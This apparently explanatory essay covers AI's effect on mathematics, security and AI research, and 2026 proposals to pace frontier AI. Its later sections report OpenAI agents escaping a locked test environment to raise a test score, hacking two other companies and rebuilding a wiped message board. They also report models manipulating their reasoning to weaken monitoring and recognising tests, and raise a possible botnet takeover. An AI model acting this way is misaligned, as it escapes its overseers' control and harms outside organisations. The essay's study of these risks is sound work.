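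Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Buzzard does not expect the tests he recommends to expose problems in OpenAI's code, and objects only that nobody has yet run them systematically. On this evidence, people can check far more mathematics with Lean than without it, but they can still fall behind, because someone has to compare each formal statement with the one in the paper.

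Running the check can be difficult too. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had been working on his own formal version of a more modern proof. When he tried to run Anthropic's 13 million lines of code, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. In this case mathematicians had studied the original proof for three decades, and understood it, before a computer verified it.

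Mathematicians can also use the new tools to check their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper in Lean. AI therefore makes human work easier to check, as well as adding to the work that needs checking. But some of the people who know Lean best are wary of haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

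The number of papers can also overwhelm people before anyone checks a proof. On 1 October the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. The total can still grow under the cap if more people submit, and the cap doesn't help show which papers are correct.

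### Whether a solution still brings understanding

Checking shows mathematicians that a result is true, but many of them care more about why it is true. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

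Famous problems used to be a good proxy because solving one required a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss the idea, simplify it and connect it with earlier work, until a textbook could explain it to students. The medallists fear that companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can do this, and that students will lose the problems they used to learn from. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

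Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave one of the two responses. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together over time, as they have with difficult human proofs.

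The October manuscripts gave the medallists some support. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, quoted an assessment that most of them were hard to read, even for experts. According to the assessment, people would eventually read, understand and if necessary repair the proofs, and write clearer versions, though this would take time. Someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got one, according to the same assessment. In Rost's terms, at least some of these papers are opaque but not incomprehensible.

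### How researchers caught up with one proof

Three weeks after the manuscripts, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and this time people caught up quickly. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about a list of yes-or-no questions. Each condition in the puzzle specifies answers to three of the questions, and at least one of those answers must be chosen. The task is to determine whether any set of answers meets every condition. With n questions there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, so 100 questions give about 10³⁰.

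Known methods were much faster than trying them all, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth was unavoidable. Their hypothesis is that there is a fixed number c > 0 such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) time. Researchers then proved that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, sets out OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out less important factors, the new method takes time

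2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The O notation leaves out a constant factor. The rest of the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n. This fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The result overturned a basic assumption of the field, but it did not make ordinary puzzles of this kind any easier in practice.

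OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same week. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The server that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts", so people could check the result before they fully understood it.

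Understanding followed within weeks:

- By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof written for simplicity instead of the best possible bound. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. He had not verified the original himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.
- On 21 November, Siggy (2026), in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers.
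- By 28 November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Mazor and Pass say the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT heavily to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into proofs. This fits Nguyen's prediction that people will make sense of AI's mathematics over time, and AI may help people do so faster.

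Still, complexity theorists had worked with the hypothesis for 27 years without refuting it, and two companies' models did so within days of each other. People caught up quickly partly because nearly everyone in the field wanted to understand this result. OpenAI planned to work with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study it. There are too few leading experts to give hundreds of less famous results the same attention, so many of the October papers may go years without a clear explanation, even if none of them is beyond human understanding.

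### Security flaws that wait for repair

A mathematician can leave a proof unread for a year without hurting anyone. Someone responsible for a computer network has less time to check a flaw that AI finds, because an attacker's AI may soon find the same one.

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

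That steady share suggests that AI has not made the typical flaw more likely to be used in an attack. But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. If the share also holds for the newest flaws, the number that attackers use has about doubled. The low share would also be more useful to defenders if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would use.

Checking whether a reported flaw is real is often fairly easy, because someone can run the attack on a test machine and see if it works. Repair usually takes longer. A maintainer has to find the cause, change the code without breaking programs that depend on it, test the change and get users to install it. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix (Infosecurity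 Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

The ledger may lag behind the repairs, and many of the reports may be recent. People could also understand every flaw and still fall behind, since a maintainer who fixed one a day would need more than 13 years to fix 4,866. Large companies can work much faster. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. That count doesn't include flaws still waiting to be fixed, but it shows that a company with enough staff and automation can raise its pace a great deal.

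### The PHP emergency

In October, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested whether defenders could act in time. Researchers had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and reported the flaws to its maintainers. They released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

Word of the flaws leaked early. Website owners feared that attackers with AI could work out how to exploit them before everyone had installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

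In terms of Wiener's condition, AI shortened the time defenders needed to notice the problem by helping to find the flaws. It probably also shortened the time they had to prevent harm, because attackers could use it to study the leak. The organisations that limited access accepted a small, certain loss to avoid a much larger one, and they did not need to understand the flaws in detail to do so.

By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation. People had intervened in time, at least for those first five days, but they had advantages that they may not have again. Researchers who wanted the flaws fixed had found them, the maintainers could write the fixes quickly, and a website can go offline for a few hours without much harm, which is much harder for a hospital or a power grid.

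### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

If AI came to do most AI research, people might have to keep up with a much faster source of change. The best-known measure of how well AI competes with people at software and research tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in 2025. Its researchers work out a horizon in four steps:

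1. They collect tasks that a computer can score and time skilled people doing them.
2. They have an AI attempt each task several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as the human time grows.
4. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. A task exactly as long as the horizon gives p = 1/2. An AI with a ten-hour horizon does not necessarily work for ten hours. It has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert ten hours, and it may finish in minutes. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which in the 2025 paper was about a fifth as long.

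METR found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In 2024 and 2025 it doubled closer to every four months. Extending the trend for two years would multiply the horizon by about 11 at the seven-month rate and by 64 at the four-month rate.

METR's time-horizon estimates have become very uncertain as models have improved. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, three months later, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that the model could already do nearly all the tasks in METR's test suite.

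The formula shows why people have trouble measuring AI progress, even with a test they wrote themselves. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people eight hours, and a model completes 80% of them. Its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the test, so the estimated horizon depends on b, the steepness of the curve. The horizon is 16 hours if b is 2, 32 hours if b is 1, and 128 hours if b is one half. Only longer tasks could settle this, and they are expensive because METR has to find experts and pay them to spend days or weeks on each one.

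### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which the company published on 18 November, estimates that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

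The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly that length, well below METR's February estimate for an older model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since they come from different models, tasks and ways of judging success. But the difference is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job a company can safely give an AI. Daily work depends on half-stated aims and unfamiliar code, and automatically scored tests have to leave most of this out.

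The time the agents save depends on their success rate, which doubled from March to October, and almost as much on how quickly people can check their work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher starts from scratch if the agent has failed. At March's success rate, the average task would take the researcher 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or about 2.8 hours, which is only 7% faster than working alone. At October's rate, it would take about 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as working alone. If checking took two hours, using the agent would take longer on average than working alone, even at October's rate.

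### Choosing which experiments to run

People have often assumed that they would still choose the experiments after AI learned to carry them out. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested this assumption with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The name comes from "taste", researchers' word for good judgement about what to try. Each test-taker designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so a person could not fall behind merely by programming more slowly.

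Researchers recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments, so it needed a little over 40% as much to do equally well. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held steady until October, the best model in December would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

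The test covered only eight tasks, each with a measurable result, so it doesn't show that AI is better at deciding which questions matter. Ord and Patel disagree on that point in the case of mathematics. But the experts lost on these tasks, where many researchers would have expected to win. They could still check the outcome by measuring whether an experiment improved the result, even when they did not see why the model had chosen the experiment.

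### Whether AI research has sped up

AI may do more of the research without speeding it up overall. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI was already writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

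If people take part in nearly nine changes out of ten, they can still catch many mistakes. They are also likely to slow the work down, like the manager in the gradual disempowerment example who approves every decision. The steady index is harder to interpret. AI could be helping a lot while the remaining improvements get harder to find, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. In that case, progress would slow if researchers stopped using AI, even though using it had not visibly sped anything up.

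*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reports an interview published on 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His remark appears to conflict with the October report, though both could be true if AI had become one of the main sources of gains but the rate of improvement had not changed. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between them. The October report is better evidence about speed because it uses an index tracked over time, while an executive has reason to stress how advanced his company's methods are.

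METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks, which helped change Patel's mind, is also consistent with Google DeepMind's report. A company can do its well-scoped tasks twice as fast and still wait for computing power, long training runs and decisions about what to build. None of these figures measures how well researchers understand what their AI systems have done.

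| Field | What AI produced | What people could check | What they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: October manuscripts | 722 papers on 372 problems | About 45% had some Lean code, which did not always cover the main theorem | Experts found most of the papers hard to read |
| Mathematics: Exponential Time Hypothesis | Two refutations, from OpenAI and Anthropic | A Lean proof was available from the start | Only some parts at first, then much more after simpler proofs |
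| Software security | Most of the increase to over 100,000 recorded flaws | Individual reports, but far faster than they could repair the flaws | Usually enough to fix a flaw once someone had time to study it |
| AI research | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, and better choices of experiment in TasteVal | Results with a clear measure; people also took part in 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind | Not measured |

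## 2026: proposals to hold AI to a pace people can follow

In 2025 and 2026, a growing number of people, including some who run AI companies, proposed slowing AI development, whereas better training, brain implants and AI assistants are attempts to make people faster.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence went furthest, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. This implies that development had run ahead of both safety research and public consent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised the statement, and more than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The statement is short and does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how anyone would enforce a ban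 on a government that rejected it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, had published a more detailed plan earlier that year in *Keep the Future Human*. He argued that AI becomes very hard to control when a single system is highly intelligent, general and autonomous, and that systems that lack at least one of these properties can remain tools. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is extremely capable, but it does only that job, and only when somebody asks. Aguirre wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies use to train and run the largest models, and to hold companies strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties.

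People would not have to out-think such tools to use them safely. Drexler made the same argument for separate AI services. Both plans face difficulty because customers want general systems that work alone for hours, and several companies were selling them by late 2026.

### The July letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

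*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises a United Nations panel's account of the incident. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. In terms of Wiener's condition, the engineers noticed the traffic early but took about two months to understand it.

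A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They want the effort to be international because no company or country can slow the others down by itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains.

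The signatories worried that AI research would speed up before anyone had a working way to slow it down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz took the number of signatures as evidence that many people inside these companies expect this to happen soon and are terrified of it.

### Why monitoring is getting harder

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a more technical way of falling behind. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning. It rewards models for good results without grading that reasoning, so training gives them no direct reason to hide bad intentions there.

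Pachocki gives three reasons why this works less well with newer models. Their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, software tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. He expects AI progress to depend more and more on how far people can trust their monitoring, and he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

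He hopes voluntary slowdowns will spread until companies have common minimum safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. He thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, but he rejects racing ahead at all costs.

OpenAI was nonetheless directing its own research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believes it is the only way to stay among the leaders. He added that this did not mean greatly accelerating the research was the right choice for everyone collectively. In another post that week, OpenAI stressed that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to pause. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed at least one human intervention.

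### Amodei's two essays

Six days after Pachocki, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that unchecked progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI incident, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

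Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei had seen little sense in the slowdown proposed in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn about the dangers from them. He thinks that even one or two extra years for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

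On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, the law would contain five main requirements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
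3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding. He doesn't object to using AI to write code that filters training data, which is already routine.

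Anthropic also took steps on its own. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research, though it can use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay freed staff for security work, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

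### What a wait would buy

METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days in recent years. If progress stopped completely during a wait of d days, the growth forgone would be a factor of

2^(d/131).

| Length of wait | Growth forgone, at most | New generations possible in a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.37 times | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.61 times | 4 |

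A wait of 60 to 90 days therefore reduces the horizon a model reaches by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. A model that would have reached 16 hours might reach only 10 or 12. If AI's help has since halved the horizon's doubling time, the factors are 1.9 and 2.6.

These figures are upper limits, because researchers would go on working with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast. In a wait of W days, the company would still do what the new model could have helped it do in W/s days, so the real delay is

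W(1 − 1/s).

If the new model makes research 1.3 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays progress by only about three weeks. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days. The rule would slow companies only a little while AI gives them modest help, but much more if an intelligence explosion began, when people would most need the time.

A 90-day wait for each new model would also rule out the simplest kind of runaway growth, in which infinitely many doublings fit within two years. If each doubling needs a new model, at most eight can fit in that time. But a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too small to count. Regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last wait, and METR has already found it hard to measure how capable the best models are.

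### What people could check in that time

OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand what the traffic in May meant. An investigation that long would roughly fit within a 60- to 90-day wait, but not a 14-day one.

Testers could also run many trials, say 1,000 a day for 90 days. If they saw nothing dangerous in those 90,000 trials, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous behaviour is below about 1 in 30,000. At that rate, a company that gave the model a million tasks a day could still have about 33 dangerous incidents daily. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and models can sometimes recognise a test. Waiting a few months would also not reveal harm that takes years to appear.

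### Objections from people who want to go faster

The most common objection is that rivals would not wait. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by continuing whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Parekh reports that Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Two full 90-day delays could use up a six-month lead if Chinese companies did not wait.

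Amodei would have the law bind American companies together and use export controls on advanced chips to hold China back. Outside evaluators would show each company that the others were complying. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than experiments on a new model, so inspectors of AI companies would need much deeper access. Anthropic's own behaviour supports the objection about competition, since it adopted a 14-day wait and wants 60 to 90 days only if its competitors have to wait too.

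David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also raises the question of who would benefit most. Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor. But the law would apply only near the frontier, and a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly slow the leaders, giving smaller companies time to catch up. The objection is stronger against the fifth requirement, because Anthropic could gain a great deal if the safety standards for training a powerful model happened to match its own methods.

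Slower progress could also delay cures. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if AI would one day end it, about 150,000 more people would die for each 90 days of delay. That would be a terrible loss, but the same delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 55,000. Biologists could still use a new model during the wait, since the limit covers only research on AI capabilities. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Venkatesh Rao expects pacing to bring the benefits sooner, because he thinks smoother progress would be faster in the end.

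### Critics who want a full halt

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's September plan as slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises this to 85 km/h and repeats that the driver has to stop. He calculates that if people are only six generations of models away from losing control, a 14-day wait for each generation would gain 84 days in total.

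The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the waits Amodei wants in law, which is at least close to the one or two years he thinks alignment researchers could use well. Anthropic's 84 days fall far short of that. The main disagreement is whether a year or two would be enough. People who accept MIRI's argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction think that nobody knows how to align one, and that a fixed delay would therefore end with the problem unsolved. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, so its length would depend on results instead of a date.

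Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei mostly asserts that companies can do this safely, without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices, because the strategy gives them a reason to race too.

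Häggström wants companies to stop even if their rivals do not, and to use the decision to warn the public. A company that did so would lose much of its influence over how others build AI, but its warning would be far more believable than one made in an essay.

### Where US law stood in early December

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress on 4 December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

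| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

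The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it would grow about 18-fold in that time.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Amodei also wants to leave in place. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for overriding state laws, because different rules in every state would be costly and confusing. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three such laws, calls the summer's incidents a "warning shot".

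Courts may act before Congress does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### Governing and doing a task

Slowing AI down gives people more time to make decisions, but they might still choose to let AI make those decisions. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society and Altman warned against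 losing "agency and control", though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He also accused his rivals of taking positions based on "vibes". Axios stood by its report, which had cited his earlier remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address those remarks.

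Anthropic's CEO opposes letting AI govern people but has a mixed view of letting it do tasks. He thinks giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

The distinction between AI doing tasks and AI governing is clear for a car whose passenger chooses the destination, but much less clear for a city council that has AI plan its police patrols, then rank applicants for housing, then draft the budget. Each of these is a task, and the council still votes. But if its members can no longer judge the drafts or do without them, they can't really refuse them, and AI is governing the city in practice.

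### What it takes to say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues build their October paper on this point. They argue that people give control away to AI "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it from them. They distinguish technical control, which means that somebody could stop a system, from institutional control, which means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time they need to decide to stop it.

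For example, an engineer may notice an agent reaching the internet during a test. The off switch is of little use unless logs show her what the agent is doing, she can stop it without asking permission, her pay and promotion don't depend on the test going ahead, and she has time to act before the damage is done.

Other industries give individuals the authority to stop work. Before a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. At most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Amodei's second requirement would give outside testers authority, and his third would give evaluators information.

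For the element of time, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it. A company that builds a new model every 60 days but needs 90 days to check each one would build six in a year and could check only about four. Regulators could use these figures to set the length of a wait, whereas Amodei had to suggest a round number.

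Checks could also become faster. Blycha and colleagues propose that governments register every AI agent under a legally responsible person, and that software test each of the agent's acts against the law as it happens. Such software could keep up with an agent that makes thousands of decisions a minute, but like Wiener's fuse, it depends on someone having foreseen what should trigger it.

As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who can stop an AI system. Contracts and laws would follow. They looked at fifty older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. That is encouraging, although a list of well-known safeguards probably leaves out many single rules that led nowhere.

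They also set a standard for answers. A company should name the person who decides, give a date and a number that others can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested, or admit that there is none. Anthropic has used such a stop, a six-week delay that Amodei put his name to. But Anthropic chose the length and will decide when the delay ends, so it shows only that somebody inside the company can refuse to go ahead.
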